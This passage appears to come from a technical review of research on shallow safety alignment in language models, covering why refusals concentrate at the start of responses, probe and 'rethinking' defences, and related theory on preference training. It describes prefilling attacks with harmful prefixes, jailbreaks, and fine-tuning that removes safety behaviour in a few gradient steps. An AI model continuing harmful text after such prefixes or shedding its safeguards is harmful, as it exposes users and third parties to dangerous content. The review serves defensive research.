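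Without rethinking, Claude Sonnet 4 mostly continued after harmful prefixes of 100 tokens, but with it the model refused more than 95% of requests even after 500-token prefixes. The second version skips the extra writing and instead runs the probe on the inserted header, stopping the response if the probe detects harm.

The results for Gemma-2-9B after a 500-token harmful prefix cover four sets of harmful requests. The last column gives the share of safe XSTest requests that each method wrongly refused or flagged.

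| Method | Refusals after the prefix | Safe requests refused or flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0–1.3% | 14.0% |
| Asking the model whether its response was harmful | 95.0–99.2% | 20.6% |
| Rethinking | 79.2–93.6% | 6.2% |
| Probe on the header | 99.7–100% | 0.4% |

For the three defences, Zhang and colleagues counted only the requests that the added check flagged, so the probe's 0.4% doesn't mean that it eliminates false refusals. Gemma would still refuse about 14% of the safe requests by itself. On seven benchmarks of ordinary questions, including maths and coding, the probe flagged at most 1.8%.

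The probe also worked on harmful answers that Gemma wrote itself. Four kinds of jailbreak succeeded against Gemma-2-9B more than 50% of the time without a defence and 2% of the time with the probe. The probe can't have done this just by recognizing an author, because the harmful answers in its training data came from a jailbroken GPT model. The harmful prefixes in the prefix test also came from a jailbroken GPT model, so the author's style may have raised the scores there.

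### Registering harm without acting on it

These results make it likely that a model can represent harm internally at any depth of a response and still continue. The clearest case is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model on which rethinking worked less well. The probe still caught nearly every harmful prefix, so the information was present even at the inserted header, but the model often failed to refuse.

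Rethinking acts at the same tokens where the probe finds the signal, and in better-aligned models it changes what the model does, which a probe alone can't do. To show that the model refuses because of that signal, someone would still have to delete the signal at the header and check that the refusals disappear.

The success of rethinking is also evidence against the idea that the signal comes too late. Claude Sonnet 4 could still refuse after 500 harmful tokens once it was given a header. Rethinking in effect gives the model another first token, where its safety training is strongest. It therefore uses shallow alignment repeatedly and doesn't make the model more likely to stop mid-sentence on its own.

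The signal at the header is also hard to remove by fine-tuning. After 1,000 steps of fine-tuning on harmless instructions, the probe still detected more than 99% of 100-token harmful prefixes. After fine-tuning on harmful answers, it detected about 90% in Gemma-2 and nearly all in Llama-2. This agrees with what Zhao and colleagues found for the judgement of requests.

Each probe check takes about 25 milliseconds however long the response is, while a separate guard model takes almost 500 for a response of 10,000 tokens. But a user may see some harmful text before a check stops the response. The probe also needs access to the model's activations, so outsiders can use only rethinking on a model like Claude. Anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can switch off both versions.

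### Why a refusal signal doesn't guarantee a refusal

Park and Kim (2026), in *Inference-Time Vulnerability Beyond Shallow Safety*, found that inserting a few tokens at any step of a response could substantially change how safely the model behaved afterwards. How closely a model's activations lined up with refusal directions did not predict how well it withstood such insertions, so developers can't measure its robustness that way.

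This is compatible with the success of Any-Depth Alignment, in which Zhang and colleagues' probe detects harm in existing text and software then stops the response. Park and Kim instead asked whether an internal signal predicts what the model itself will do after someone changes the text. The inserted tokens become part of the prefix and alter every later activation, so a reading taken beforehand can quickly become outdated.

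A model can begin by refusing and then produce harmful content even when nobody inserts anything. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) describes tests on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a coding model. Of ten requests with an initial refusal probability between 0.3 and 0.6, nine led to a response that began with a refusal and then turned harmful. Ten requests are very few, but the pattern remained common at higher probabilities. Qi and colleagues saw the reverse in base models, where supplying a refusal opening usually kept the rest of the response safe.

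Park and Kim conclude that safety training should work on the process of generation, and they train models on responses with simulated insertions. Their finding means that even when a model shows a strong refusal signal, testers still need to insert harmful text at several points in the response and read what the model writes next.

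## Why does safety training change the start of a response most?

Zhang and colleagues' header experiments showed that aligned models have the ability to refuse even 500 tokens into a harmful answer. Safety training usually fails to teach them to use that ability mid-answer. Four groups of researchers have tried to explain why, and they disagree about what is missing later in a response. If training lacks the right examples, developers can write them, but if the training objective ignores late tokens, more examples of the usual kind won't help.

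### Refusals that nobody writes

Qi and colleagues give the simplest explanation. People who write example refusals for SFT turn the request down at once. They rarely write a response that gives three steps of lock-picking instructions and then refuses, so the model has almost no late refusals to learn from.

In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never begins a harmful response, so it gets almost no training in stopping partway through one. If it complies with one harmful request in a hundred, a batch of 1,000 responses to such requests contains about ten in which a late refusal could improve the score.

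Qi and colleagues offer this explanation in a few sentences, as a high-level account of their KL profile, and don't test it separately. It also leaves open whether a model learns a behaviour slowly because it rarely comes up in training, or doesn't learn it at all because the training objective provides no signal for it.

### Expected harm, one token at a time

Young argues for the second possibility. The argument starts from $h_t$, the expected harm of a response given its first $t$ tokens. Averaged over the tokens the model might write at position $t$, $h_t$ equals $h_{t-1}$, which makes the sequence a martingale, like a gambler's fortune in a fair game. This must hold because if expected harm could be predicted to rise at the next token, its current value would be too low.

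The harm of a finished response is therefore its expected harm at the start plus all the jumps along the way:

$$\text{Harm}(y) = h_0 + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Delta_t, \qquad \Delta_t = h_t - h_{t-1}$$

The harm information $I_t$ is the average squared jump at position $t$. Because the jumps are uncorrelated, these averages add up to the total variance of harm.

Suppose a model's responses to a harmful request have three tokens. At token 1, the model complies with probability 0.5 and otherwise refuses, and a refusal is always harmless. If it complies, token 2 makes the answer harmful with probability 0.8. Token 3 is a punctuation mark and doesn't affect whether the response is harmful.

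Expected harm starts at 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Compliance raises it to 0.8 and refusal lowers it to 0, a jump of 0.4 either way, so $I_1$ = 0.16. After compliance, token 2 moves expected harm from 0.8 to 1 (a jump of 0.2) or to 0 (a jump of 0.8). The average square of these jumps is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16, and since the model complies half the time, $I_2$ = 0.08. $I_3$ is 0. The three add up to 0.24, which is the variance of a yes-or-no outcome with probability 0.4.

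### The gradient at one position

To see how this affects training, Young asks how expected harm changes with the model's parameters. By a standard identity from reinforcement learning, the gradient of expected harm is the average over responses of the harm score times the sum of $\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})$ over all positions. Each term in the sum, called a score function, is the direction to move the parameters to make token $y_t$ more likely.

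Young then replaces the harm score with the starting value plus the jumps and checks which products survive. The starting value drops out because the score function averages to zero. Jumps before position $t$ drop out for the same reason, since they are already fixed when the model picks $y_t$. Jumps after position $t$ average to zero whatever $y_t$ was. Only the jump at position $t$ remains:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[\text{Harm}] = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\Big[\text{Cov}\big(h_t,\ \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

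A position therefore contributes to the gradient only if expected harm depends on which token is chosen there. At every position past the harm horizon, all possible next tokens leave expected harm the same, so the covariance is zero and the position contributes nothing.

In the example, suppose training can separately adjust each token's logit (the raw score the model turns into a probability). The gradient of expected harm is then 0.20 for the choice to comply, 0.08 for the harmful choice at token 2, and zero for token 3.

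Young also covers the case where harm is almost settled. The squared size of a position's gradient is at most its harm information $I_t$ times a constant that limits how strongly the model's probabilities respond to its parameters. This guarantees a weak gradient when harm information is low, but the gradient can also be weak when harm information is high.

If the usual KL penalty is the only part of the training objective acting on a token, the model keeps predicting that token as the base model did. Young concludes that "standard alignment objectives cannot produce deep alignment, regardless of optimization quality", and proposes adding a separate penalty for failing to recover from harmful prefixes.

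### Decided, or only rarely visited?

This conclusion requires harm to be settled early, but harm information can also be low because the model rarely complies. Suppose earlier training has already cut the probability of compliance from 0.5 to 0.01, as SFT on ordinary refusals might. $I_2$ then falls from 0.08 to 0.0016, even though harm is still as undecided after compliance as it was before that training, with the answer turning harmful 80% of the time.

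*When to Stop Penalizing Actions?* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for robots, helps distinguish the two cases. It applies the same martingale to the probability that a task succeeds. In a state with success probability $P$, the remaining outcome information is $P(1-P)$, however rarely the robot reaches that state. In the example, the remaining information after the model complies is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, whether it complies half the time or one time in a hundred.

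Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive a formula that shows both factors at once. When training nudges the logits after some prefix, the resulting change in the model's chance of a safe response is proportional to

$$\underbrace{\pi(\text{prefix})}_{\text{how often the model gets here}} \times \underbrace{p\,(1-p)}_{\text{how undecided the outcome is}}$$

where $p$ is the chance that the response ends safely from here. A third factor measures how far the next token separates safe responses from unsafe ones.

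Huang and colleagues add that earlier tokens usually have larger prefix probabilities, and connect this to shallow alignment. That holds for any single prefix, so this factor makes particular late prefixes less important, including the harmful ones an attacker would insert. But it doesn't make late positions as a whole less important, because the probabilities of all prefixes of a given length add up to 1 as long as responses don't end early.

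When a prefix is rare, the gradient of expected harm after it shrinks, but the KL penalty there shrinks by the same factor. Rarity therefore slows training without changing the best balance between the two, which matters for Young's claim that shallow alignment is optimal.

The usual objective has an exact solution if the model can assign any probabilities to responses. The solution multiplies the base model's probability of each response by $e^{-\lambda\,\text{Harm}}$, where $\lambda$ is the weight on harm, and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Here is that solution for the three-token example with $\lambda$ = 5, where the base model complies half the time. The second column uses a base model that almost never turns back after complying.

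| | Base model harmful 80% of the time after complying | Base model harmful 99.9% of the time after complying |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal probability of complying | 17% | 0.8% |
| Optimal probability of harm after complying | 2.6% | 87% |

In the first case the best solution is deep, because the model still starts to comply fairly often but then nearly always becomes harmless. In the second it is shallow, because the model almost always refuses at the first token, and when it does comply, it usually goes on to cause harm. So the objective favours shallow alignment when the base model hardly ever becomes harmless by itself after starting to comply, but it doesn't rule out deep alignment in general.

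After 40 harmful tokens, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful responses to 57% of requests. The outcome could still be undecided at that point, but the model might instead always cause harm on some requests and never on others. The evidence is clearer for newer models such as Qwen3-8B, whose rate was 96.1% after a full harmful opening. Even if every request had the same 96.1% chance of ending in harm, the average of $p(1-p)$ would be only 0.037, against a maximum of 0.25, so harm is close to decided for that model once the opening is in place.

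But these are aligned models, and the table depends on the base model. The horizon also depends partly on the model's own behavior. If a model always continues harmfully after "Sure, here is how", then in Young's sense harm is decided at that point, and reinforcement learning can't reward a harmless continuation that the model never produces. A different model could follow the same opening with a harmless response.

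### What the harm score leaves out

Young's paper has no experiments and treats the harm score as fixed and known, but the choice of score affects where the horizon falls. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) defines harm so that a harmful response stays harmful whatever follows. Under this definition, once a model has given dangerous instructions, stopping doesn't lower the harm score, so every later token lies past the horizon. If the score instead rose with each further usable step, training would still reward the model for stopping partway.

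Under the same definition, the start of a refusal doesn't settle whether the response is harmful, because harmful text could still follow. That would also require refusals to be permanent. *Safety Alignment Depth in Large Language Models* (2025) models text generation as a chain of random steps and describes the desirable case as one where refusal is a state that the response never leaves. Young points out that this earlier work describes shallow alignment without explaining why training produces it. Real refusals are only approximately permanent. A model can stop refusing when someone inserts harmful text, and the coding model from the previous section sometimes refused and then complied unprompted.

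In practice the score comes from a reward model trained on people's choices, and Young notes that this model may have its own harm horizon. For example, if it has learned to check for an apology in the first sentence, that sentence will determine its scores, even where the real harm depends on the tenth.

Young's analysis also applies to one prompt at a time. A model could be deeply aligned on requests like those in its training data and shallowly aligned on unfamiliar ones.

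### Refusals that continue themselves

Lyu and colleagues start from the fact that a base model, given the start of a refusal, will usually finish it. If the model already predicts the rest of the refusal well, training on the rest can teach it little.

Their theorem assumes an extreme version of this, which they call autoregressive consistency. Past some position $t_c$, the base model gives the actual next token a probability above $1 - \epsilon$, for an arbitrarily small $\epsilon$. They assume this for both refusals and harmful answers.

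The argument then runs through the softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities. When one token already has nearly all the probability, changing the logits barely changes the result. With two possible tokens, a small increase $\delta$ in the first one's logit raises its probability by $p(1-p)\,\delta$. That is 0.25$\delta$ when $p$ is 0.5 and about 0.01$\delta$ when $p$ is 0.99. In general, if $A_t$ is the matrix of all these responses at position $t$, then

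$$\|A_t\|_F^2 < 2\epsilon$$

where the left-hand side is the sum of the squared entries. If the probabilities at late positions barely respond to the logits, they barely respond to the parameters either. One training step therefore leaves those positions almost unchanged, the model is still nearly certain there, and the same reasoning covers the next step. Lyu and colleagues prove this for both SFT and DPO.

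The proof caps the learning rate so that all the training steps together can't move late positions past a set tolerance. Any smooth model stays close to its starting point if training moves it little enough, so part of the conclusion comes from the cap. The cap is higher for more consistent models. With a tolerance of 0.01, a perfectly consistent model can move about fourteen times as far as one with $\epsilon$ = 0.5. The theorem also assumes that training succeeds at the early positions.

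The larger problem is that real models aren't close to certain. Lyu and colleagues measured an average probability of about 0.5 at late positions, which they describe as support for a softer version of the assumption. They are right that 0.5 is high for ordinary prose, where many wordings would work. But at $\epsilon$ = 0.5 the bound above becomes 1, which every probability distribution satisfies.

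In SFT, the later tokens of a refusal could together still contribute far more gradient than the first few. The gradient of a token's loss with respect to the logits has a size between $(1-p)$ and $\sqrt{2}\,(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the correct token. Tokens with an average probability of 0.5 therefore have an average gradient size between 0.5 and 0.71, and no token can exceed about 1.41. Qi and colleagues quote a 325-token refusal by Llama-2-7B-Chat. If the tokens after the fifth in a refusal of that length had an average probability of 0.5, the gradient sizes of those 320 tokens would add up to at least 160, and those of the first five to at most about 7.

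Late tokens do supply gradient in SFT, but it mostly teaches the model how to phrase a refusal already under way, which doesn't help it break off a harmful answer it has started. These gradients may also partly cancel across examples, because refusals differ more in their fiftieth word than in their first.

*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) supports the idea that stock openings make first-token gradients add up. It measures the variety of the opening tokens by their stable rank, roughly the number of independent directions that a set of vectors fills. The stable rank is 1 if all 100 refusals in a training set open with the same token, and 4 if they divide evenly among four opening tokens. When every example pushes towards the same first token, the gradients tend to share a direction, and the paper conjectures that this contributes to the refusal direction in the activations.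 A shared first token is realistic, since nearly every refusal that Gu and colleagues collected from newer models began with "I".

### DPO does train on harmful answers

Neither of the first two explanations fully covers DPO. Qi and colleagues' point about missing examples concerns SFT and reinforcement learning. In DPO, the rejected response is often a complete harmful answer, so the model sees late harmful text and learns to make it less likely. Young groups DPO with reinforcement learning, but the zero-gradient theorem concerns an average over responses the model writes itself. DPO uses fixed pairs, and its gradient at a late token of the rejected answer is generally not zero.

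Lyu and colleagues' derivation shows two reasons why this may still not teach recovery. The gradient for the pair has the form

$$-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta k)\,\Big(\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^w_t \mid x, y^w_{<t}) - \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^l_t \mid x, y^l_{<t})\Big)$$

where $k$ is how far training has widened the gap in log-probability between the preferred and rejected responses. The factor $\sigma(-\beta k)$ is the same for every token and starts at one half. With $\beta$ = 0.1, it falls to about 0.05 once the gap reaches 30, whichever tokens produced the gap. Large changes near the start can therefore weaken learning everywhere else.

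The other reason is that DPO lowers the probability of the particular harmful token in the rejected response. After "First, insert the", it makes "wrench" less likely, but the probability can shift to "pick", which continues the harmful instructions. The preferred response refuses right after the prompt, so the training data includes harmful text late in a response but no example of a refusal that follows such text.

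### Do gradients fade along a response?

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues suggest a more general cause in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, the AAAI-26 version of their preprint. They argue that training on text one token at a time weakens the gradient at later positions, whatever the method, so safety training never completes the change it starts. They propose to complete it with further training aimed at tokens that the base model still favours.

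Two mechanisms have been proposed to explain why safety training changes the start of a response most. The first is that early tokens have shorter chains of dependency, so their gradient is stronger, while the gradient for later tokens is diluted because they depend on more context. The second is that early tokens influence all later predictions, so they receive gradient from more terms of the loss than late tokens do.

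The first mechanism doesn't fit the models in question, which are all transformers. Each prediction passes through the same number of layers, whether it is for token 3 or token 300, and attention connects it directly to every earlier token. The second mechanism is true of activations, but the model uses the same weights at every position. Also, the gradient that flows back from later losses through an early token mainly trains the model to make that token's activations useful for later predictions, rather than to change what it writes early on.

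Pretraining is an even bigger problem for the idea that gradients generally fade with position. It uses the same kind of loss, so if the idea were right, base models would be worse at predicting later tokens. Lyu and colleagues found that base models predict late tokens better than the first few.

Bach and colleagues give a formula for the size of the gradient at each position but don't report measuring it. They do report base-favoured tokens, which the base model rates as more likely than the aligned model does. Some of these tokens must exist wherever the two models differ, because probabilities add up to 1 and raising one token's probability lowers another's, so even a perfectly safe model would have them. They attribute the high count at early positions to a struggle between the two models and the lower count later to insufficient gradient, so it's hard to say what count would have contradicted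 the theory.

Their formula for accumulated error has a similar problem. It counts any departure from the base model as an error, but when a model responds to a harmful request, the departure at the first token is the refusal that safety training is meant to produce.

### What the evidence favours

The closest thing to a direct measurement comes from fine-tuning that undoes safety training. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers, and found that the loss and gradient were much larger over the first few tokens than at later positions. Six gradient steps raised the model's harmful-response rate from 1.5% to 87.9%.

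The loss followed the same pattern, and it depends only on the probability the model gives each token. An aligned model gives a low probability to a compliant opening when the request is harmful. Once the response has opened that way, the rest is much easier to predict. Lyu and colleagues' idea that models learn most from improbable tokens explains this pattern without any further effect of position, such as fading gradients.

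A second piece of evidence is that late positions learn readily when the examples change. Fine-tuning the same model with an ordinary SFT loss on refusals that begin after harmful text raised its KL far into the response. This strongly supports the view that late positions usually change little because the training data lacks such examples, not because of a built-in decay. Lyu and colleagues' account also predicts this result, because a sudden apology in the middle of a harmful answer is very unexpected. Young welcomes such training too but treats it as a change of objective, so the disagreement about whether "more data" can help is mostly about wording.

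Zhang and colleagues' header experiments point the same way, since the refusals they triggered came at late positions.

| Explanation | Training it covers | What late tokens lack | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | SFT, reinforcement learning | examples and practice of turning back | recovery examples deepen the change |
| Young | reinforcement learning | any effect on the harm score | proof, no experiments |
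| Lyu and colleagues | SFT, DPO | anything unexpected to learn from | proof under near-certainty; measured probabilities around 0.5 |
| Bach and colleagues | all of these | gradient strength | no measured gradients; pretraining counts against it |

The first three are largely compatible, and an inequality links the second and third. If one next token has 99% of the probability, the variance of $h_t$ at that position can't exceed 0.0099, because expected harm changes only in the remaining 1% of cases. A model that continues whatever it has started therefore gives reinforcement learning little to learn from. Most likely, ordinary training data contain refusals only at the start, base models then continue both refusals and harmful answers, and reinforcement learning seldom discovers how to recover from a harmful opening. How much each part contributes is unknown, since none of these papers measured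 gradients at each position during safety training.

### Why late KL can't prove depth

Young's theory also predicts that the trained model will stay close to its base model at positions where harm information is close to zero, and that for small $\lambda$ the KL will be at most proportional to $\lambda^2 I_t$. This seems to match the falling KL curve that Qi and colleagues found.

The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because Young's KL is an average over text that the aligned model writes itself, while Qi and colleagues measured theirs on harmful answers. In the first column of the earlier table, for example, the KL at token 1 is 0.24. At token 2 it is 1.45 after compliance but only 0.25 when averaged over the model's own responses, most of which are refusals. The KL would therefore rise steeply on harmful answers but stay flat on the model's own text.

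The prediction also assumes that each position has its own parameters. Young drops this assumption in an appendix, and KL divergence at late positions can then rise as a side effect of training on early tokens.

When two positions share a parameter, training can change both equally even if only one affects harm. Suppose position 1 has a harm gradient of 0.2, position 2 has none, and both respond to their parameter with strength 1. For small changes, the KL at each position is half the square of the change in its parameter. If the positions have separate parameters, the first parameter moves by 0.2$\lambda$ and the second doesn't change, so the KL is 0.02$\lambda^2$ at position 1 and zero at position 2. If they share a parameter, the penalty counts both positions, so the parameter moves by only 0.1$\lambda$. The KL is then 0.005$\lambda^2$ at each position, which makes the profile flat.

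Young proves that any such change past the horizon is uncorrelated with expected harm, because expected harm no longer varies there and so can't correlate with anything. The result therefore shows only that late changes in real models can be irrelevant to safety, not that they are. The late KL of about 0.5 that Bach and colleagues measured could well be a side effect of this sort, since much of the difference between the models was in punctuation.

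An experiment in the same paper suggests that not all of the difference is a side effect. Bach and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct four harmful tokens. At each later step, they lowered the logits of tokens that the base model favoured more than the aligned model did, in proportion to the gap. This exaggerated the difference alignment had made. The harmful-response rate fell from 47.5% to 0.2%, which would be surprising if the difference were unrelated to harm.

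However, the intervention began at the fifth token, where the original difference is still fairly large, and it raised the KL to between 6 and 10. A model changed that much might also produce text too odd to be harmful. Its scores on standard benchmarks mostly stayed within two points, but most of those tests don't require long answers.

Young suggests a test that would separate the two kinds of change. It would give the base model and the aligned model the same harmful prefixes of different lengths, and at each length measure the KL and the probability that the next token starts a recovery, such as "Sorry". If late KL is only a side effect, it will be above zero while the two models are about equally likely to recover. Young hasn't run this test. Checking only for apologetic words would miss a model that stops or turns vague, so someone would also need to judge the full continuations.

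## Is the quality of an answer also settled early?

Most requests to a language model are harmless, and users mainly want a good answer. The style of that answer seems to take shape early, much as refusals do, but its correctness often depends on much later tokens.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The idea that alignment changes little is older than the work on shallow refusals. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues reported that 1,000 carefully chosen example responses were enough to turn a base model into an assistant. Their superficial alignment hypothesis is that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment mostly teaches it which formats to use with people.

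In the same year, Lin and colleagues compared the next tokens that base and aligned models chose, and found that the differences were often stylistic. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) summarizes evidence of this kind, reporting that almost all the differences were in discourse markers, polite phrases and safety disclaimers, while the content words stayed the same. The hypothesis is about the kind of token that changes, not its position, but openings contain many tokens of this kind.

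*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) objects that nobody had defined terms such as "knowledge" and "capabilities", so supporters and critics could argue while meaning different things by them. It proposes measuring a task by the length of the shortest program that reaches a given performance on it. By that measure, a pretrained model makes strong performance attainable, but getting its best performance typically takes a program of megabytes to gigabytes.

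A more direct measurement comes from *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, whose linear layer, as an earlier section described, removed most of the early KL between base and aligned models. The layer adjusts only the last step, in which the model turns its activations into a score for each possible token. Everything the base model computes before that stays as it was. The researchers trained the layer to imitate the aligned model's probabilities, then tested how much of the aligned model's performance it reproduced:

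| Model and test | Base | Base with linear layer | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, school maths correct | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% |
| Llama-2-13B, school maths correct | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% |
| Llama-2-7B, true and informative answers | 34% | 66% | 68% |
| Llama-2-13B, true and informative answers | 23% | 55% | 71% |
| Llama-2-7B, harmful responses | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-2-13B, harmful responses | 80% | 0% | 0% |

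The layer reproduced all of the safety improvement but only 53% to 62% of the maths improvement. The safety result is weak evidence about depth, because none of the test responses started with a harmful prefix.

One of the maths problems was to find the total price of three kinds of pastry. The base model just added up the three prices per dozen and got $203. With the linear layer, it began "To find the total cost" and worked out the three subtotals correctly, but added them up to $894 instead of the correct $694, which the aligned model gave. The opening words led the model to a sensible method, but one wrong digit near the end still made the answer wrong.

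### Preference pairs cut short

Training on preferences might favour early tokens because the preferences themselves depend mostly on how responses begin. Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Shallow Preference Signals*. (The first author is Xuan Qi, while Xiangyu Qi led the refusal experiments.) They took datasets of preferred and rejected responses, kept only an initial fraction of each response, and trained reward models on the shortened pairs, starting from Google's small Gemma-2B.

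These reward models were tested on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs in which the reward model should give the better response a higher score, so guessing would be right half the time. Language models wrote the responses in the first three datasets. In SHP, people wrote the responses and also chose between them.

| Training data | Full responses | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
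|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.9% | 75.9% | 76.4% | 70.0% | 69.9% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.9% | 73.3% | 71.9% | 70.2% | 63.6% |
| RLHFlow | 66.0% | 72.2% | 69.7% | 62.4% | 55.6% |
| SHP | 70.1% | 70.6% | 69.9% | 68.8% | 67.1% |

The reward models did about as well with the first 40% to 50% of the tokens as with full responses, and on RLHFlow they did better. Qi, Qiu and colleagues included SHP, whose responses were written by humans, because the pattern might have come from the way language models write, with a strong start that the rest continues. The pattern also appeared in SHP, where the reward models did only three points worse with the first quarter of the response than with all of it.

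Large changes in individual categories partly cancel out in the overall scores. With the first 40% of the Skywork responses, accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 80.7% to 70.4%, while accuracy on reasoning rose from 70.4% to 81.0%. If refusals are settled early, accuracy on safety should fall less than accuracy on chat when responses are cut. It did on Skywork, where safety lost two points at the 25% cut and chat lost 21. But on UltraFeedback, safety lost almost seven points and chat only three.

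In another test, they trained separate reward models for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and following instructions. Average accuracy was 88% with full responses, 87% with the first 40% of each response and 70.5% with the first 10%. Guessing gives 50%, so the first 10% gave a little over half the improvement over guessing that full responses did.

They also used the shortened Skywork pairs for DPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with GPT-4o judging the resulting model's answers against those of a standard competitor. These are the win rates, adjusted for the length of the answers:

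| Before DPO | Full responses | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21.5% | 24.9% | 25.2% | 24.9% | 23.5% | 21.1% |

The test has 805 questions, so each of these rates has a standard error of about 1.5 points, and the small advantage of the 50% cut is within sampling error. The more important result is in the last column, where DPO on only the first quarter of each response brought no improvement. That quarter is 100 tokens in a 400-token response, whereas five harmful tokens were enough to cause most of the rise in Llama-2-7B-Chat's harmful-response rate. The preference signal is therefore stronger in the first half of a response than in the second, but it isn't confined to the first few tokens, as refusals nearly are.

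DPO does change a model's predictions more at the start of a response. Qi, Qiu and colleagues used 1,000 ordinary instructions to compare a Llama-3 model before and after DPO. The KL divergence between the two versions was high over the early tokens and then fell. Refusals can't explain this, since the instructions came from general-purpose datasets.

They then had the two models write responses together. In one version, the DPO model wrote the first tokens and the earlier model wrote the rest. In the other, the DPO model chose a token only where the two models' probabilities differed by more than a set amount, at any position. Both versions earned more reward for the same total KL than a baseline that blended the two models at every token. They read this as further evidence that the signal is in the early tokens. But the second version ignores position, so its success is equally consistent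 with the idea that a limited number of tokens matter, wherever they occur.

### Real quality or first impressions

A good start could be evidence of a good answer. One of the paper's examples asks whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger. The two responses give different answers in their first sentence, and the rest of each response only justifies its answer. For questions like this one, a judge can tell which response is better from the first sentence alone.

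But judges may also favour whatever they notice first. Qi, Qiu and colleagues cite earlier findings that format, length and even emojis sway judgements of quality, and much formatting is visible in the opening lines. Cutting responses to a fixed percentage can also preserve differences in length. If one response has 500 tokens and the other 300, keeping the first 40% of each leaves 200 and 120, so a reward model can still learn to score the longer one higher.

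The benchmarks can't settle this, because they rely on preference judgements too. If GPT-4o gives higher ratings to responses with good openings, a model trained on openings will score well. Qi, Qiu and colleagues warn that alignment with shortened data "only improves the performance on metrics" and may lead away from what people value.

Shortened data would leave out errors like the one in the pastry problem. The correct answer and the $894 answer both start with a sensible plan and correct subtotals. Cutting both to their first 40% would leave two equally good beginnings, with one labeled as better. A reward model could learn nothing useful from that pair, and the same problem would arise with any fault that appears only late in a long response.

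Reasoning accuracy complicates this worry, because it rose from 59.8% to 83.7% on RLHFlow when the responses were cut in half, although late errors should matter most in reasoning. Qi, Qiu and colleagues attribute such gains to the removal of noise. The full responses may have taught the reward models something misleading, or the benchmark's good and bad solutions may also differ in ways unrelated to late mistakes. Both explanations seem more likely than reward models getting better at spotting late mistakes by never seeing the ends of responses.

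A cleaner test would use two kinds of response pairs. In the first, both responses have the same first half, but only one goes wrong later. In the second, a clumsy opening leads to a correct answer and a polished opening leads to a wrong one. If reward models trained on openings failed on both kinds, the early signal would mostly reflect first impressions. *Shallow Preference Signals* doesn't include such a test, so its experiments show where a learnable signal lies but not how much of it reflects quality.

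### Training on the tokens the model finds unlikely

Another way to choose tokens for training is to ignore position and pick those that the model finds unlikely. Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *ConfPO*, did this with SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model. SimPO scores each response by the average log-probability of its tokens and trains the model to give the preferred response the higher score. ConfPO takes the average over only part of the response:

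$$r(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{|S|} \sum_{t \in S} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

$S$ contains the tokens whose probability is at or below the average for that response. If five tokens have probabilities of 0.90, 0.20, 0.95, 0.60 and 0.85, the average is 0.70, and ConfPO trains on the second and fourth. In practice, ConfPO used about 40% of tokens early in training and between 45% and 49% at the end.

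Yoon and colleagues chose these tokens because they found that unlikely tokens produce larger gradients in preference training, as in SFT. A few tokens supplied most of the gradient.

A large gradient doesn't have to be a useful one, so they also compared the trained models. These are win rates on the same 805 questions, again adjusted for length but with a different judge:

| Tokens used in training | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
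|---|---|---|
| all | 27.1% | 27.0% |
| random selection of the same size | 23.3% | 24.0% |
| low-confidence tokens | 28.9% | 28.3% |

Training on only the high-confidence tokens brought no gain over the starting model and sometimes made it worse. The results with randomly selected tokens show that using fewer tokens doesn't help by itself. ConfPO's advantage over SimPO, which uses all tokens, is small, between 0.3 and 2.1 points in the four models tested. Part of it may come from tuning, since Yoon and colleagues took SimPO's settings from its original paper and used different ones for ConfPO. ConfPO's token selection improved DPO by more, from 18.1% to 23.3% for Mistral and from 25.4% to 29.4% for Llama.

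For chat, a little under half of the tokens contain about all of the useful signal if they are selected using the model's confidence. Shortening responses to their first half gave a similar result. The two sets of tokens overlap because the first few tokens of a response are the hardest for base models to predict, as Lyu and colleagues measured on responses to harmful requests. But a set that covers 45% of a response must also include many later tokens.

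### Forks in reasoning

Research on reasoning models offers a sharper test, because a maths answer is either right or wrong and no judge's taste comes into it. Developers train these models with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the final answer. The usual measure of uncertainty in this work is the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities:

$$H_t = -\sum_v \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

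In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) computed the entropy for more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote while solving competition problems. About half had an entropy below 0.01, which means that the next token was practically certain. Only 20% had an entropy above 0.672, which is roughly the entropy of a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 60% and 40%. Wang and colleagues call the most uncertain tokens forking tokens. These were often words such as "however", "thus" or "suppose", where the reasoning could take another direction. The most certain tokens completed words or formulas.

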